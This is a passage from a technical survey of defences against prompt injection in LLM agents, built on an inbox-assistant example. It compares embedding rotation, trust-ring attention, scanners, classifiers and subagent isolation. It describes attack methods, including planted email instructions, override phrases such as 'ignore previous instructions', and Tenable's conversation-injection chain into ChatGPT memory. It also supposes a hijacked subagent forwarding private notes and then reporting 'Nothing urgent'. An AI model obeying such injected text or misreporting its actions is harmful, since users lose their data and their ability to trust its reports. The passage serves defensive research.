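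An attacker might write fake markers into an email to make part of it look like an instruction. Zhao and colleagues tried five patterns of fake markers, and the highest attack success rate on any model was 0.5%. But they had used the same five patterns in training, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a new pattern, let alone an attack designed to get around the defence. A harness can prevent exact copies of the real markers by never converting outside text into marker tokens.

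### Rotating the data

A boundary marker may be thousands of tokens away from the sentence it is meant to neutralise. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, label every token instead. In an ordinary model, the word "forward" enters the network with the same embedding whether the owner or a stranger wrote it. If *e*(*x*) is the embedding of token *x*, ASIDE uses

*e*(*x*) when *x* is part of an instruction, and *R* *e*(*x*) when *x* is part of the data.

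*R* is a fixed rotation that takes the numbers in the embedding two at a time and turns each pair (*a*, *b*) by 90 degrees, into (−*b*, *a*). An embedding of (3, 1, 2, 5) would become (−1, 3, −5, 2). The rotated embedding is at a right angle to the original, because each pair contributes *a*·(−*b*) + *b*·*a* = 0 to their dot product. The same rotation applies to every data token, so the distances and angles between their embeddings don't change. The harness determines which tokens are data, and the text of an email can't change that.

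Zverev and colleagues added the rotation to six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 51,800 ordinary tasks that contained no attacks. For comparison, they gave the unmodified models the same training, along with text markers and a prompt explaining which part was data.

To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction either in the instruction part or in the data part. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction only in the first case. ASIDE raised the score by between 12 and 44 percentage points. It also lowered the average success rate of injections:

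| Test | Text markers and prompt | ASIDE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ's attacks, first set | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ's attacks, second set | 45% | 36% |

The averages combine very different results. On the second set of StruQ's attacks, the rate fell from 24% to 11% for Mistral 7B but rose from 45% to 50% for Llama 2 7B. The models' ordinary ability hardly changed, except that Mistral did worse on one of the two measures and slightly better on the other.

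Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the rotation was responsible. In a trained ASIDE model, they gave the injected words the unrotated embeddings that instructions normally have. The model then followed the injected instructions almost twice as often.

An assistant that obeyed 28% of hostile emails would be useless. But the training contained no attacks, so these figures measure the effect of the label alone, and a developer could combine it with the kind of training that StruQ uses. It is less clear how ASIDE would work in a real session, because the experiments used one instruction and one piece of data, and Zverev and colleagues leave longer conversations to later work. The status of text can change during a conversation. If the assistant reads the email about version 2.4 and writes "The team has agreed on 2.4" in its report, the harness would need a rule for whether that sentence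 is still data.

### Limiting attention by source

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) gives the assistant's own text a separate label. It sorts tokens into four "rings": the developer's instructions (0), the assistant's earlier text (1), the user's messages and other trusted text (2), and untrusted outside text (3). The harness assigns each token a ring, and the network adds a learned vector for that ring to the token's embedding.

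The more important change is in how the attention heads score earlier tokens. When token *i* scores token *j*, the score becomes

**q**ᵢ·**k**ⱼ/√*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ).

The first part is the usual score, calculated from the content of the two tokens. *B* is a number that depends only on their rings, *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ. At the start of the training against injections, *B* is strongly negative when a token from the assistant or the user scores an untrusted token, and zero otherwise. Training then adjusts it. Because softmax uses exponentials, subtracting 10 from a token's score would divide its weight relative to the others by about 22,000. (The 10 is only an illustration, since the researchers don't publish their value.)

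They first trained the modified models on 105,000 general examples to restore their ordinary ability, then on about 60,000 examples with and without injections. To see what the rings add, they also gave unmodified models the training against injections. With Llama 3 8B, attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Test | Original model | Trained, without rings | Trained, with rings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
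| SEP, same kind of attack as in training | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| PI-Attack | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Math-Tutor | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% |

The rings made almost no difference on familiar attacks but helped on unfamiliar ones. The difference was largest with Mistral 7B, where 17.8% of the PI-Attack injections succeeded without rings and 0.03% with them.

Almost all the protection comes from *B*. When Zhang, Huang and Gu set *B* to zero in the trained Llama model, between 68% and 90% of attacks succeeded, far more than against the original model. A harness that mistakenly labelled an email as trusted might therefore leave the owner worse off than with no defence.

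To test ordinary ability, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 compare each modified model's answers to 805 requests with the original model's answers. A score of 50% means no change. Llama scored 48.8%, Qwen2.5 7B 60.9% and Mistral 42.7%.

These results look better than they are because of how the researchers labelled their examples. In the training data and the SEP test, they placed an injected command inside a document and put only the command in ring 3, leaving the rest of the document in ring 2. The labels therefore already showed the model where the attack was, whereas the only information available to a real harness is that the whole email came from outside.

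If the harness puts the whole email in ring 3, the network suppresses all of it. Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that legitimate documents are suppressed too. The inbox assistant would be safe from the stranger's email but might be unable to tell the owner what any email said. The ability test wouldn't reveal this because it consists of general requests, not questions about untrusted documents. The researchers suggest dividing outside text into finer rings, or suppressing it only moderately and having a separate detector look for commands.

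### Is perfect separation impossible?

None of these methods stopped every attack in every test. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) argues that no defence inside an ordinary model can be guaranteed to stop every attack.

They begin with a property called semantic-faithful control. Let *s* be the trusted instructions, and let *u* and *u*′ be two versions of an outside text with the same meaning, such as an email in plain text and the same email in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. Let *C* stand for the model's decisions about whether to refuse, call a tool or save a memory. The property requires that

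if *u* and *u*′ mean the same, then *C*(*s*, *u*) = *C*(*s*, *u*′).

The argument has three premises:

1. **The model can't be certain where a text came from.** Trusted and untrusted text pass through the same network. If *P* and *Q* are the distributions of its internal representations for the two kinds of text, even the best possible guess about the origin is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV(*P*, *Q*)), assuming that both kinds are equally common. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. At 0.9, the error would be 5%.
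2. **Untrusted text reaches the part of the network that makes decisions.** The model can't summarise an email without attending to it.
3. **Training covers a finite number of examples.** There is no end to the ways of writing the same message.

Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside the shared network can guarantee the property for every input.

The proof relies mostly on its third premise. Good behaviour on the training examples doesn't prove good behaviour on all others, so training alone can't provide a guarantee. But the proof then concludes that the property actually fails for some pair of texts, which doesn't follow. A model that had learned to refuse every tool call and save nothing could meet all three premises and still treat the two texts in every pair alike.

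The first premise is also weaker than it looks. The same word has the same embedding in an instruction and in an email, so the distributions clearly overlap when the text enters the network. Pant and colleagues assume that they also overlap in deeper layers, where the model has taken the context into account. Their supporting measurements on Llama 3.1 8B use a different statistic, from which one can't calculate the error. Zverev and colleagues found that even in ordinary fine-tuned models, a simple classifier could reliably distinguish instructions from data after several layers.

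Semantic-faithful control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. An assistant that forwarded the deployment notes whether the stranger wrote in plain text or base64 would satisfy semantic-faithful control. One that archived the plain-text email but moved the base64 copy to spam would violate it, even though nobody had hijacked the assistant.

Even if the conclusion is right, it rules out only perfect prevention. A defence that cuts the attack success rate from 74% to 2% still stops most attacks, though it guarantees nothing, and Pant and colleagues agree that imperfect defences are worth having. They tried five injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The attempts changed the wording of some answers, but neither model followed the injected instructions.

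The argument also doesn't cover models that separate the two kinds of text by design, for instance with separate encoders or with masks that block attention between them. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE as an early example. An attacker can't forge the rotation, but after the first step the rotated tokens pass through the same attention heads as everything else and can influence the same decisions. ASIDE reliably marks where each token came from, but nothing forces the network to use that information, and many injections still succeeded.

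An attention mask could guarantee that an email never influences the assistant's decisions by preventing the assistant's tokens from attending to it, directly or through other tokens. But the assistant then couldn't read the email at all, which is a stronger form of the problem with ring 3. To keep the assistant useful and still have a guarantee, the harness has to control what the model can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends assuming that the model may have been hijacked and having a program outside it check each action against fixed rules, such as a rule that blocks mail to unknown addresses.

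### The three emails in a data channel

Suppose the inbox assistant runs on a model with a good data channel, and the harness marks everything from the mail tool as data. The model will probably treat the stranger's email as something to report, and tell the owner that someone has asked for her deployment notes.

The email about version 2.4 passes through the data channel unchanged. It contains no command for the model to ignore, and the model is supposed to use data when it answers questions. If the owner asks the assistant to deploy the version the team agreed on, the assistant may call the deployment tool with 2.4. It would be following only her instruction, but using a false value from the email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives this as a reason that separation alone is unlikely to be enough.

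The label could still help a model judge whether a claim is true. A model might learn to trust the owner's statement about her team's plans more than an unverified email. But sometimes the email is right, for instance when a colleague writes that version 2.3 has a serious bug. The model would have to judge how credible each source is on each subject, and these methods teach it only whose instructions to follow.

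The newsletter is also data, and marking it as data doesn't make it shorter. Strong suppression in ring 3 would reduce the attention it gets, but would also make it unreadable when the owner asks for a digest. Even a suppressed newsletter would still separate Monday's remark from Tuesday's question, and in experiments by Du and colleagues, distance alone lowered accuracy.

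## Can a scanner check incoming text according to the authority of its source?

The harness can check an email before the model reads it, instead of relying on the model to treat the email as data. It can do this with a scanner, a program that examines incoming text and decides whether it may enter the context window. A scanner requires no change to the model, so developers who build on another company's model can add one. The harness can also give the scanner the exact source of each text.

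A scanner can rank sources by authority, so that the owner's words may override an email but not the reverse. It can also rank them by how much checking they get, so that a stranger's email gets a slow, compute-intensive check while the owner's message gets a quick one or none. A scanner can use either ranking without the other.

### Prompt Control-Flow Integrity

Alam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity*, describe a scanner based on authority. The name comes from a security technique that stops attackers from diverting a running program. The scanner sits between the application and the model, and receives each request in labelled segments: system (S), developer (D), user (U) and retrieved documents (R). Their order is

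S > D > U > R.

A lower-ranked segment may contribute content but must not override a higher-ranked one. Trained role hierarchies aim for the same rule inside the model. Here, a program enforces it in three stages:

1. **Lexical screening.** The scanner searches the user and retrieved segments for suspicious phrases, such as a command to ignore previous instructions. This produces a risk score but never blocks a request by itself.
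2. **Role-switch detection.** The scanner looks for text that imitates a higher role, such as a line beginning with "system:". It can remove the false label and forward the rest.
3. **Policy rules.** If a forbidden pattern appears in a user or retrieved segment, and the request also has a system or developer segment, the scanner blocks the request.

Each request ends in one of three outcomes: allow, sanitise or block.

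The ranking has less effect than the formula suggests. The third stage applies the same test to user text and retrieved text, and the condition about higher segments is nearly always true because almost every product has a system prompt. In practice, the scanner checks all text the developer didn't write against a list of patterns. It might block the owner's message if she typed "disregard all above" after changing her mind.

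Alam and colleagues tested the scanner on 150 samples they had made themselves. It intercepted all 100 attacks and none of the 50 harmless requests, with a median delay of 0.04 milliseconds.

This perfect score is weak evidence. The example attack that Alam and colleagues print contains the phrase "system override" and a command to ignore all previous instructions, and both are among their examples of what the first stage looks for. A stranger's polite request to forward the deployment notes might not match any pattern. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrased attacks may get through.

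They also measured only the scanner's decisions, without running a model. In their baseline, 100% of attacks pass simply because there is no scanner, which doesn't show how many attacks a model would have followed. With only 50 harmless samples, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. The scanner handles single requests, whereas the inbox assistant has a long session, tools and perhaps a memory.

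### Classifiers

A classifier learns from examples of attacks and harmless text, so it can recognise wording that isn't on any list. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 such detectors on the kind of text an agent's tools return. Liu first ran the tool calls that solve the tasks in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacks and no language model, so that the outputs were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, repeated the calls, and labelled every output that had changed as injected.

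The results for five of the detectors show how much they differ:

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Attacks caught, τ-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 66.9% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 11.0% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 46.2% | 15.2% |
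| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 0.7% | 100.0% |

The false alarms are from each detector's default setting. To measure the attacks caught, Liu adjusted each detector to flag 1% of harmless outputs. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of its outputs, so a moderate false-alarm rate can stop most tasks. One of PIGuard's false alarms was a banking tool's message, "Password updated.", which it gave the highest possible score.

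PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on an older benchmark, BIPIA, but its training data included more than 1,000 examples from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs shared no data with any of the benchmarks. It caught only 37.7% of attacks on BIPIA but did best on both agent benchmarks, probably because its training data included documents and tool responses with planted commands. A developer who wants a scanner for an inbox should therefore test it on real tool output from that inbox.

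One detector, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of a text. With the generic label "other", it flagged 28.6% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 85.6% of τ-bench's. When Liu accurately labelled the same outputs as tool results, these rates fell to 10.6% and 4.4%. But with the threshold reset to allow 1% false alarms, the accurate label lowered detection of attacks on AgentDojo from 30.3% to 20.1%, and raised it only from 92.3% to 95.2% on τ-bench. The label mainly made Sheltron less likely to flag any tool output, and did not consistently improve its ability to tell attacks from harmless text.

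Scanners are especially likely to misjudge text about security. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a detector that scored over 0.98 out of 1 on ordinary test data, then gave it harmless prompts on security topics from public collections. The detector flagged about a third of them. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. But the scanner may well flag the newsletter in the owner's inbox if it covers software security.

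### Attackers who adapt

Liu's attacks came from fixed collections, so the detection rates are best cases. A real attacker can change an email until it gets through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who revised their attempts after each failure. The attacks came from three kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Against the adaptive attackers, the rate exceeded 90% for most of them.

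Four of the 12 were scanners. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary workplace notes, so a scanner strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of genuine mail. Combining several scanners didn't solve the problem, and neither did training the model to resist injections. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%.

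The test favoured the attackers by giving their automated search the scanner's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, which a stranger sending emails wouldn't see. But several of these scanners are free to download, so an attacker can practise on a copy. The models that the scanners protected date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models resist injections better, so an email that gets past the scanner is now less likely to succeed.

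*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that, on small open models, attacks missed by two widely used detectors succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, compared with 37% to 46% for the attacks they caught. A scanner that missed only weak attacks would still be valuable, but these results don't suggest that the missed attacks were weaker.

Nasr and colleagues still recommend scanners as one layer of defence, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

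*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) explains that provenance tracking labels everything a tool returns as untrusted, whatever the text contains, and forbids untrusted content from triggering a sensitive action such as sending mail. This avoids the need to recognise an attack, so the stranger gains nothing by rewording the email. But the harness has to work out whether a call to the mail tool came from the owner's request or from the email, which is difficult when the model has read both in one session.

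### One malicious email in 10,000

Even without an adaptive attacker, a scanner has to deal with the rarity of attacks. Suppose the inbox assistant receives 100 emails a day, each as a separate tool result. In 100 days that makes 10,000, of which one is malicious. The scanner detects 95% of malicious texts and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, which is better than most of the detectors Liu tested. The expected numbers are:

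- true alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.005 ≈ 50

So the owner gets a false alarm about every other day and, at best, one real one in more than three months. The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If π is the share of texts that are malicious, TPR the detection rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

Here, the precision is 0.95/50.95, or about 1.9%. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change it. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

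It is hard to show that a scanner is that good. Liu's largest set of harmless tool outputs had 1,533 items. A detector that flagged none of them could still have an actual false-positive rate of about 0.2%, or about 20 false alarms in 10,000 harmless emails.

Security engineers faced this problem long before LLMs. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. Shire and Kim calculate that if there were 999 harmless inputs for every injection, the precision of their two best detectors would fall to 7% and 4%.

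Published tests usually hide the effect because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined 11 evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked agents in records of their tool calls. Between 16% and 86% of the test cases were attacks or anomalies. They calculated that at a 2% attack rate, one of their own detectors would raise 12 false alerts for every true one.

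Ranking texts by how much checking they need can reduce false alarms. If 2,000 of the owner's 10,000 emails come from unknown senders, including the malicious one, scanning only those would produce about 10 false alarms instead of 50. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes a similar point about limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the cases. But the scanner would skip emails that an attacker sends from a colleague's hijacked account.

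A harness can also run a quick check on everything and a more thorough one only on what the quick check flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a system like this, although that system checks the agent's actions, not incoming text. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage had a false-positive rate of 8.5%. A second stage, which reasons about the flagged actions, reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, measured on only 52 cases.

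### Blocking, stripping or warning

With about 50 false alarms for each real one, the harness's response to an alarm matters a great deal.

If the harness blocks flagged emails, the assistant misses a harmless one every other day, and the owner may never learn that a customer wrote. The harness could ask her to decide each time, but she might soon approve every email, as she might with requests to confirm memories. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission requests, and it built auto mode partly because people stop paying attention.

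Stripping removes only the suspicious part of a message, so a false alarm does less harm, but the harness has to remove the right part. When Alam and colleagues' scanner sanitises a message, it deletes a false "system:" label and forwards the text after it. If that text contains a command that no policy rule matches, the model still receives the command.

In Anthropic's auto mode, a scanner examines tool output before the agent reads it. If a text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the scanner adds a warning to the context to treat the text as suspect and focus on what the user asked for. A false alarm does little harm, because the agent can still use the text. But the text stays in the context window, where the model may follow it despite the warning. Anthropic gives no error rates for this scanner.

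The action check provides a second barrier. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool output or the agent's explanations, so the text of a stranger's email can't influence it directly. If the email led the assistant to forward the deployment notes, the classifier would receive a tool call to send them to an outside address, but no request from the owner to do so.

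### Authority over a subject

These scanners mostly look for commands. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026), a scanner from NVIDIA, instead checks whether a source has the authority to make a particular claim. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to order from the highest-rated restaurant, and one restaurant writes in its description tags that its rating is now 4.9. The tags contain no command, and a check on the agent's actions would approve the order because it seems to be what the user asked for. PIPES flags the tags because ratings come from the delivery platform, not from restaurants.

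PIPES checks whether each part of a tool's response contains the kind of information expected there and whether it contradicts a more trusted source. Numbers and other fields with a fixed format get an automatic check that takes little compute, while an LLM checks names, descriptions and other free text. For emails and web pages, the LLM also reads up to 12 earlier messages to work out why the agent wanted the content. For example, if the agent opened the inbox to find a login code from GitHub, an email from someone else with different instructions stands out.

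Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES against an attacker that saw its reasoning and verdicts and had ten attempts in each case. The average attack success rate fell from 84.7% to 2.3% with Gemma 4 31B as the agent, and from 21.6% to 1.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Average performance on ordinary tasks didn't decline with either model. PIPES did much better than the scanners that Nasr and colleagues broke, but ten attempts is few, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing resources.

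The email about version 2.4 would probably still get through. The scheduled prompt is to report anything urgent, so the scanner has no particular sender or topic to check for, and a message about a deployment is normal in this inbox. The owner's remark about version 2.3 contradicts the email, but she made it on Monday, and by nine on Tuesday it would no longer be in the last 12 messages. Each inbox check adds about four messages to the session (the prompt, the tool call, the emails and the report), so 12 messages cover only three checks. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that a false value can pass if it fits expectations, comes from the expected source and conflicts with nothing more trusted.

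A phrase list or an injection classifier has even less to go on, because the email contains no command and no false role label.

The harness could give the scanner Monday's remark, and PIPES might flag the email. But it might also flag a genuine message that the team has switched to 2.4, since that contradicts the owner's remark too. If the harness removed that message, she could deploy the wrong version. It would be better for the assistant to warn her at eleven that an email contradicts what she said on Monday, and ask which version she wants.

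## What changes when automation runs in a context of its own?

A scanner has to decide whether each email may enter the owner's chat. The harness can avoid that decision by reading the whole inbox in a separate context window and giving the chat only a report. *SmoothAgent* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this isolation among three common ways to control context length. The others are to cut or summarise the history, and to move tool output into files that the agent can open again. Both change text already in the context, so they invalidate the prompt cache and delay the next reply. If the emails never enter the chat, its cache stays valid, though the provider still has to process the new window from the beginning.

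### A fresh session for each check

The simpler design starts a new session for every automated run, as OpenClaw does for isolated jobs. Suppose 40,000 tokens of new email, including the newsletter, are waiting at nine on Tuesday:

1. The harness creates an empty session. It adds the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the scheduled prompt, and in some products notes from long-term memory.
2. The model calls the mail tool, and the 40,000 tokens of email enter this session only.
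3. The model writes a report of 300 tokens, which the harness posts in the owner's chat.
4. The run ends. The harness may keep a transcript in storage, but the model doesn't receive it on later calls.

The next check, at half past nine, starts with no record of this one. If the nine o'clock check reported a server failure, the next may report it again, unless the harness passes on only unread emails or keeps a list of what it has already reported. The model also doesn't have the chat in its context, so it may not recognise that an email about a bug in version 2.3 is urgent on the day the owner deploys that version.

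### A subagent with a brief

With a subagent, the model in the main conversation decides what to pass on. Anthropic describes the steps in detail for Claude Code. Applied to the inbox, they would be:

1. The model in the chat writes a brief, such as "Check the inbox for anything that affects today's deployment of version 2.3, and summarise it."
2. The harness opens a new window with the subagent's own system prompt, a few facts such as the working directory, and the brief. By default, Claude Code adds the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. It leaves out the conversation, the files Claude has already read and the main conversation's automatic memory.
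3. The subagent reads the 40,000 tokens of email. Its tool calls and their results stay in its own window.
4. Its final message, the 300-token summary, goes back to the main conversation. Claude Code stores the rest in a separate file and deletes it after 30 days by default.

The subagent receives nothing from the conversation except the brief, so Anthropic tells developers to include any file paths, error messages and decisions it needs. A good brief solves the problem of the bug report that doesn't look urgent. But if the chat already contains the false claim about version 2.4, the model may copy it into the brief.

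A subagent can also answer follow-up questions. If the owner wants to know more about an email, Claude can resume the same subagent, which still has all its earlier tool results. Most of Claude Code's subagents work this way, but two built-in ones for research and planning run only once.

Claude Code has a variant called a fork, which starts with a copy of the whole conversation. As with a subagent, its tool calls stay out of the chat and only its result comes back. A fork needs no brief, and when the task requires the same background, it costs less than a fresh subagent because it can reuse the conversation's cached computation. But using a fork to check an inbox would put the owner's private remarks in the same window as the stranger's email. By default, Claude can start a fork without being asked, so a user who wants to keep her chat away from outside text has to turn this off.

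### Asking without leaving a trace

Claude Code users can also keep a question out of a working agent's history by putting "/btw" in front of it. According to Anthropic, the harness then sends the question in a separate call, along with everything already in the conversation, including tool results. The model has no tools for this call and gives a single answer. In the terminal, the answer appears in an overlay, and neither it nor the question enters the conversation history. The main agent can keep working meanwhile. Later side questions are sent with up to 20 earlier side exchanges, which form a separate history.

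OpenClaw's *BTW side questions* describes a side-question feature modelled on Claude Code's. The feature takes a snapshot of the session and prompts the model to answer only the side question, without resuming the main task.

Side questions keep the conversation from affecting the work, but the model still answers them with the work in its context. If the owner asks which version she is deploying while the assistant is halfway through a month of email, the model answers from a window full of email, and the claim about 2.4 may mislead it. The model has no tools during this call, so the stranger's email can't make it forward anything.

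An optional Claude Code feature called "You should know" uses a similar separate call. It occasionally rereads the conversation and looks for something the user may have missed, such as a doubtful result. The user receives a short note, which enters the main agent's context only if she sends it there.

The four designs differ in what they receive and what they leave behind:

| Design | What the model receives | What it can do | What the main conversation keeps |
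| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh session | standing instructions, the scheduled prompt, perhaps stored notes | use the job's tools | the report, if the harness posts one |
| Subagent | its own instructions and a brief | use the tools it inherits or gets | the final message |
| Fork | the whole conversation and a task | use the conversation's tools | the final message |
| Side question | the whole conversation and the question | answer only | nothing |

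### From 40,000 tokens to 300

Suppose the owner's chat contains 5,000 tokens. In a shared session, the model would receive about 45,000 tokens with her question at eleven. With a separate inbox check, it would receive about 5,300, none of them from the newsletter. In the earlier softmax illustration, a relevant token that scored 8 above the rest would get 6% of an attention head's weight among 45,000 other tokens and 36% among 5,300. The 300-token summary reduces the weight only slightly, from the 37% the token would get without it.

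Chroma's test on chat histories suggests that such a reduction can help a lot, but in that test people had selected the text to match the question. The subagent writes its summary at nine, two hours before the owner asks her question, so it has to predict what she will need.

If the subagent wrongly guesses that an email doesn't matter and leaves it out of its summary, the email never reaches the chat. In a shared session, the owner could ask at eleven whether a certain customer had written, and the model would at least have the email in its context. With a separate subagent, the main model has to read the inbox again or resume the subagent, and it may do neither if the subagent reported that nothing important came in. The subagent can also miss the email, because its own window still holds 40,000 tokens, and the length and distractors can still impair its performance.

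The summaries add up too. At 48 checks a day, 300-token reports total 14,400 tokens a day and about 100,000 a week, close to the length of the full histories in Chroma's test. Anthropic warns that many subagents returning detailed results can fill the main conversation. A harness can prevent most of this growth by posting nothing when a check finds nothing.

### The false claim gets shorter

What happens to the email about version 2.4 depends on a sentence in the summary. The subagent could write any of these:

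- "Nothing urgent."
- "An email from an unfamiliar address claims that the team has agreed on 2.4."
- "The team has agreed on 2.4."

The first removes the claim from the chat, but only because the subagent treated it as unimportant. The subagent could leave out a colleague's true warning about version 2.3 for the same reason. The second gives the model in the chat enough information to treat the claim as doubtful. The third gives it less information than a shared session, which would at least include the email and the sender's address next to the owner's remark. The claim may even be more prominent because the context is short.

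The subagent writes one token of summary for every 133 tokens of email, so it has to leave out nearly everything, and a sender's address is easy to drop. The brief can include an instruction to name the source of every claim. It can also include the owner's plan to deploy 2.3, so that the subagent can check the email against it. If the subagent notices the contradiction, it can only mention it in its report, because Claude Code doesn't give subagents the tool for asking the user questions.

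### The stranger's instruction

The stranger's email can do harm during the separate run or after it. If the subagent can send mail and read the deployment notes, it may forward the notes during the check and then report "Nothing urgent." The separate window protects what the owner has said in the chat, because the subagent doesn't have it, but it also hides the theft from the main conversation. When she asks at eleven whether the assistant has sent any mail today, the model has no record of the call that sent it.

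Even if the subagent can't send mail, its summary may pass the email's instruction to an agent that can. The subagent might write, "The owner's deployment notes have to go to this address before noon." The model in the chat then receives the request from a subagent it started, without the email that would show where the request came from.

Claude Code scans each subagent's final report for text that imitates the harness's own output, such as a line that begins with "Human:", and inserts a backslash so that the line reads as ordinary text. It adds a warning line if the report imitates certain system tags or mentions settings that switch off permission checks. A report that returns as the subagent's result also arrives under a header stating that instructions and approvals inside it carry no authority from the user.

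The scan never removes or rewords anything and doesn't determine whether a text is malicious. It would probably not mark the request about the deployment notes, which imitates nothing and mentions no settings, though the header would still apply. Anthropic writes that the scan isn't a substitute for restricting what a subagent can reach. In auto mode, the classifier that checks Claude Code's actions also reviews a subagent's work and final report before delivery.

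### HackedGPT

Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025), which reports seven flaws and attack techniques, shows that text could cross from a separate model into the main conversation in ChatGPT. The security researchers concluded from their tests that ChatGPT used another model, SearchGPT, to open web pages, and that SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories or conversation. In one test, ChatGPT had a stored memory to use emojis in every reply, but SearchGPT's replies contained none.

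This isolation worked as far as it went. SearchGPT readily followed instructions in web pages, but it had no private data to leak. The researchers therefore used it to reach ChatGPT:

1. A user asks ChatGPT to summarise a blog post. SearchGPT reads the page, including an instruction that an attacker has left in the comments.
2. SearchGPT follows the instruction and ends its summary with a second instruction, written for ChatGPT.
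3. The summary enters the conversation as part of ChatGPT's reply.
4. When the user sends her next message, ChatGPT receives the whole conversation again, including the second instruction, and follows it.

Tenable calls this conversation injection. ChatGPT does have access to the user's data, and the researchers got it to send private information to an outside server by exploiting another flaw, in OpenAI's check on links. They also got it to save a memory that made it repeat the leak in every later conversation. So the text of a blog comment went from an isolated model into the chat, and from there into long-term memory.

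The way the summary was returned may even have made ChatGPT more likely to follow the instruction. If OpenAI stored the summary as an ordinary reply, the text had the assistant role, whereas a page ChatGPT opened itself would normally have arrived as lower-ranked tool output.

OpenAI has fixed some of these flaws. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* records that in July 2025 the company reported a better link check and protection against links that submit a prompt as soon as the user clicks them. These changes make it harder to start an attack or get data out, but they don't stop SearchGPT's text from steering ChatGPT. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* lists no fix for the memory attack, but its timeline ends in March 2025.

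By November 2025, Tenable had confirmed that several of the attacks still worked with GPT-5, including one that used conversation injection. It demonstrated the memory attack only with the older GPT-4o. Tenable showed individual attacks without giving success rates, and both models are now out of date, so the same attacks may well fail today. But Tenable reports no change that would keep the browsing model's output out of the conversation.

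### What the separate run may do

In Claude Code, a subagent gets its own context window but not necessarily its own permissions. Unless its definition says otherwise, it inherits most of the main conversation's tools, including those from connected services such as a mail account. If the main conversation runs in a mode that approves some or all actions automatically, the subagent runs in that mode too, even if its definition asks for a stricter one. If a background subagent asks to send an email and the user allows this for the rest of the session, the permission also covers the main conversation.

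A developer can list the tools a subagent may use. For the inbox check, the list could include the tool that reads mail but not the one that sends it. The list also has to exclude tools that can send data out in less obvious ways. A background subagent in Claude Code normally keeps the tools for fetching web pages and running commands, and either could send the deployment notes to a stranger's server.

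A subagent's memory needs the same care. Claude Code can give a subagent a notes directory separate from the main conversation's memory, but turning this on automatically enables tools for writing and editing files, which a mail reader otherwise wouldn't need. Claude Code also loads the notes into the subagent's later runs, so a false claim saved on Tuesday could reappear in Wednesday's report.

The developer can also connect the mail account only to the subagent, so the main conversation has no mail tools. A planted request in the summary then can't make the model in the chat send an email directly. But when the owner asks that model to reply to a customer, it has to start another subagent, one that can send mail. The brief for that subagent comes from the chat, so it can include the planted request.

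Moving the inbox check into its own window therefore solves most of the length problem, but it makes the assistant safer only if the developer also limits the run's permissions and what it can send back. If the check has no memory and its only tool is for reading mail, it can affect the owner's chat only through its 300-token summary. If that summary is free text, it can still contain a wrong version number or a stranger's request.

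## Can results come back without untrusted text steering the assistant?

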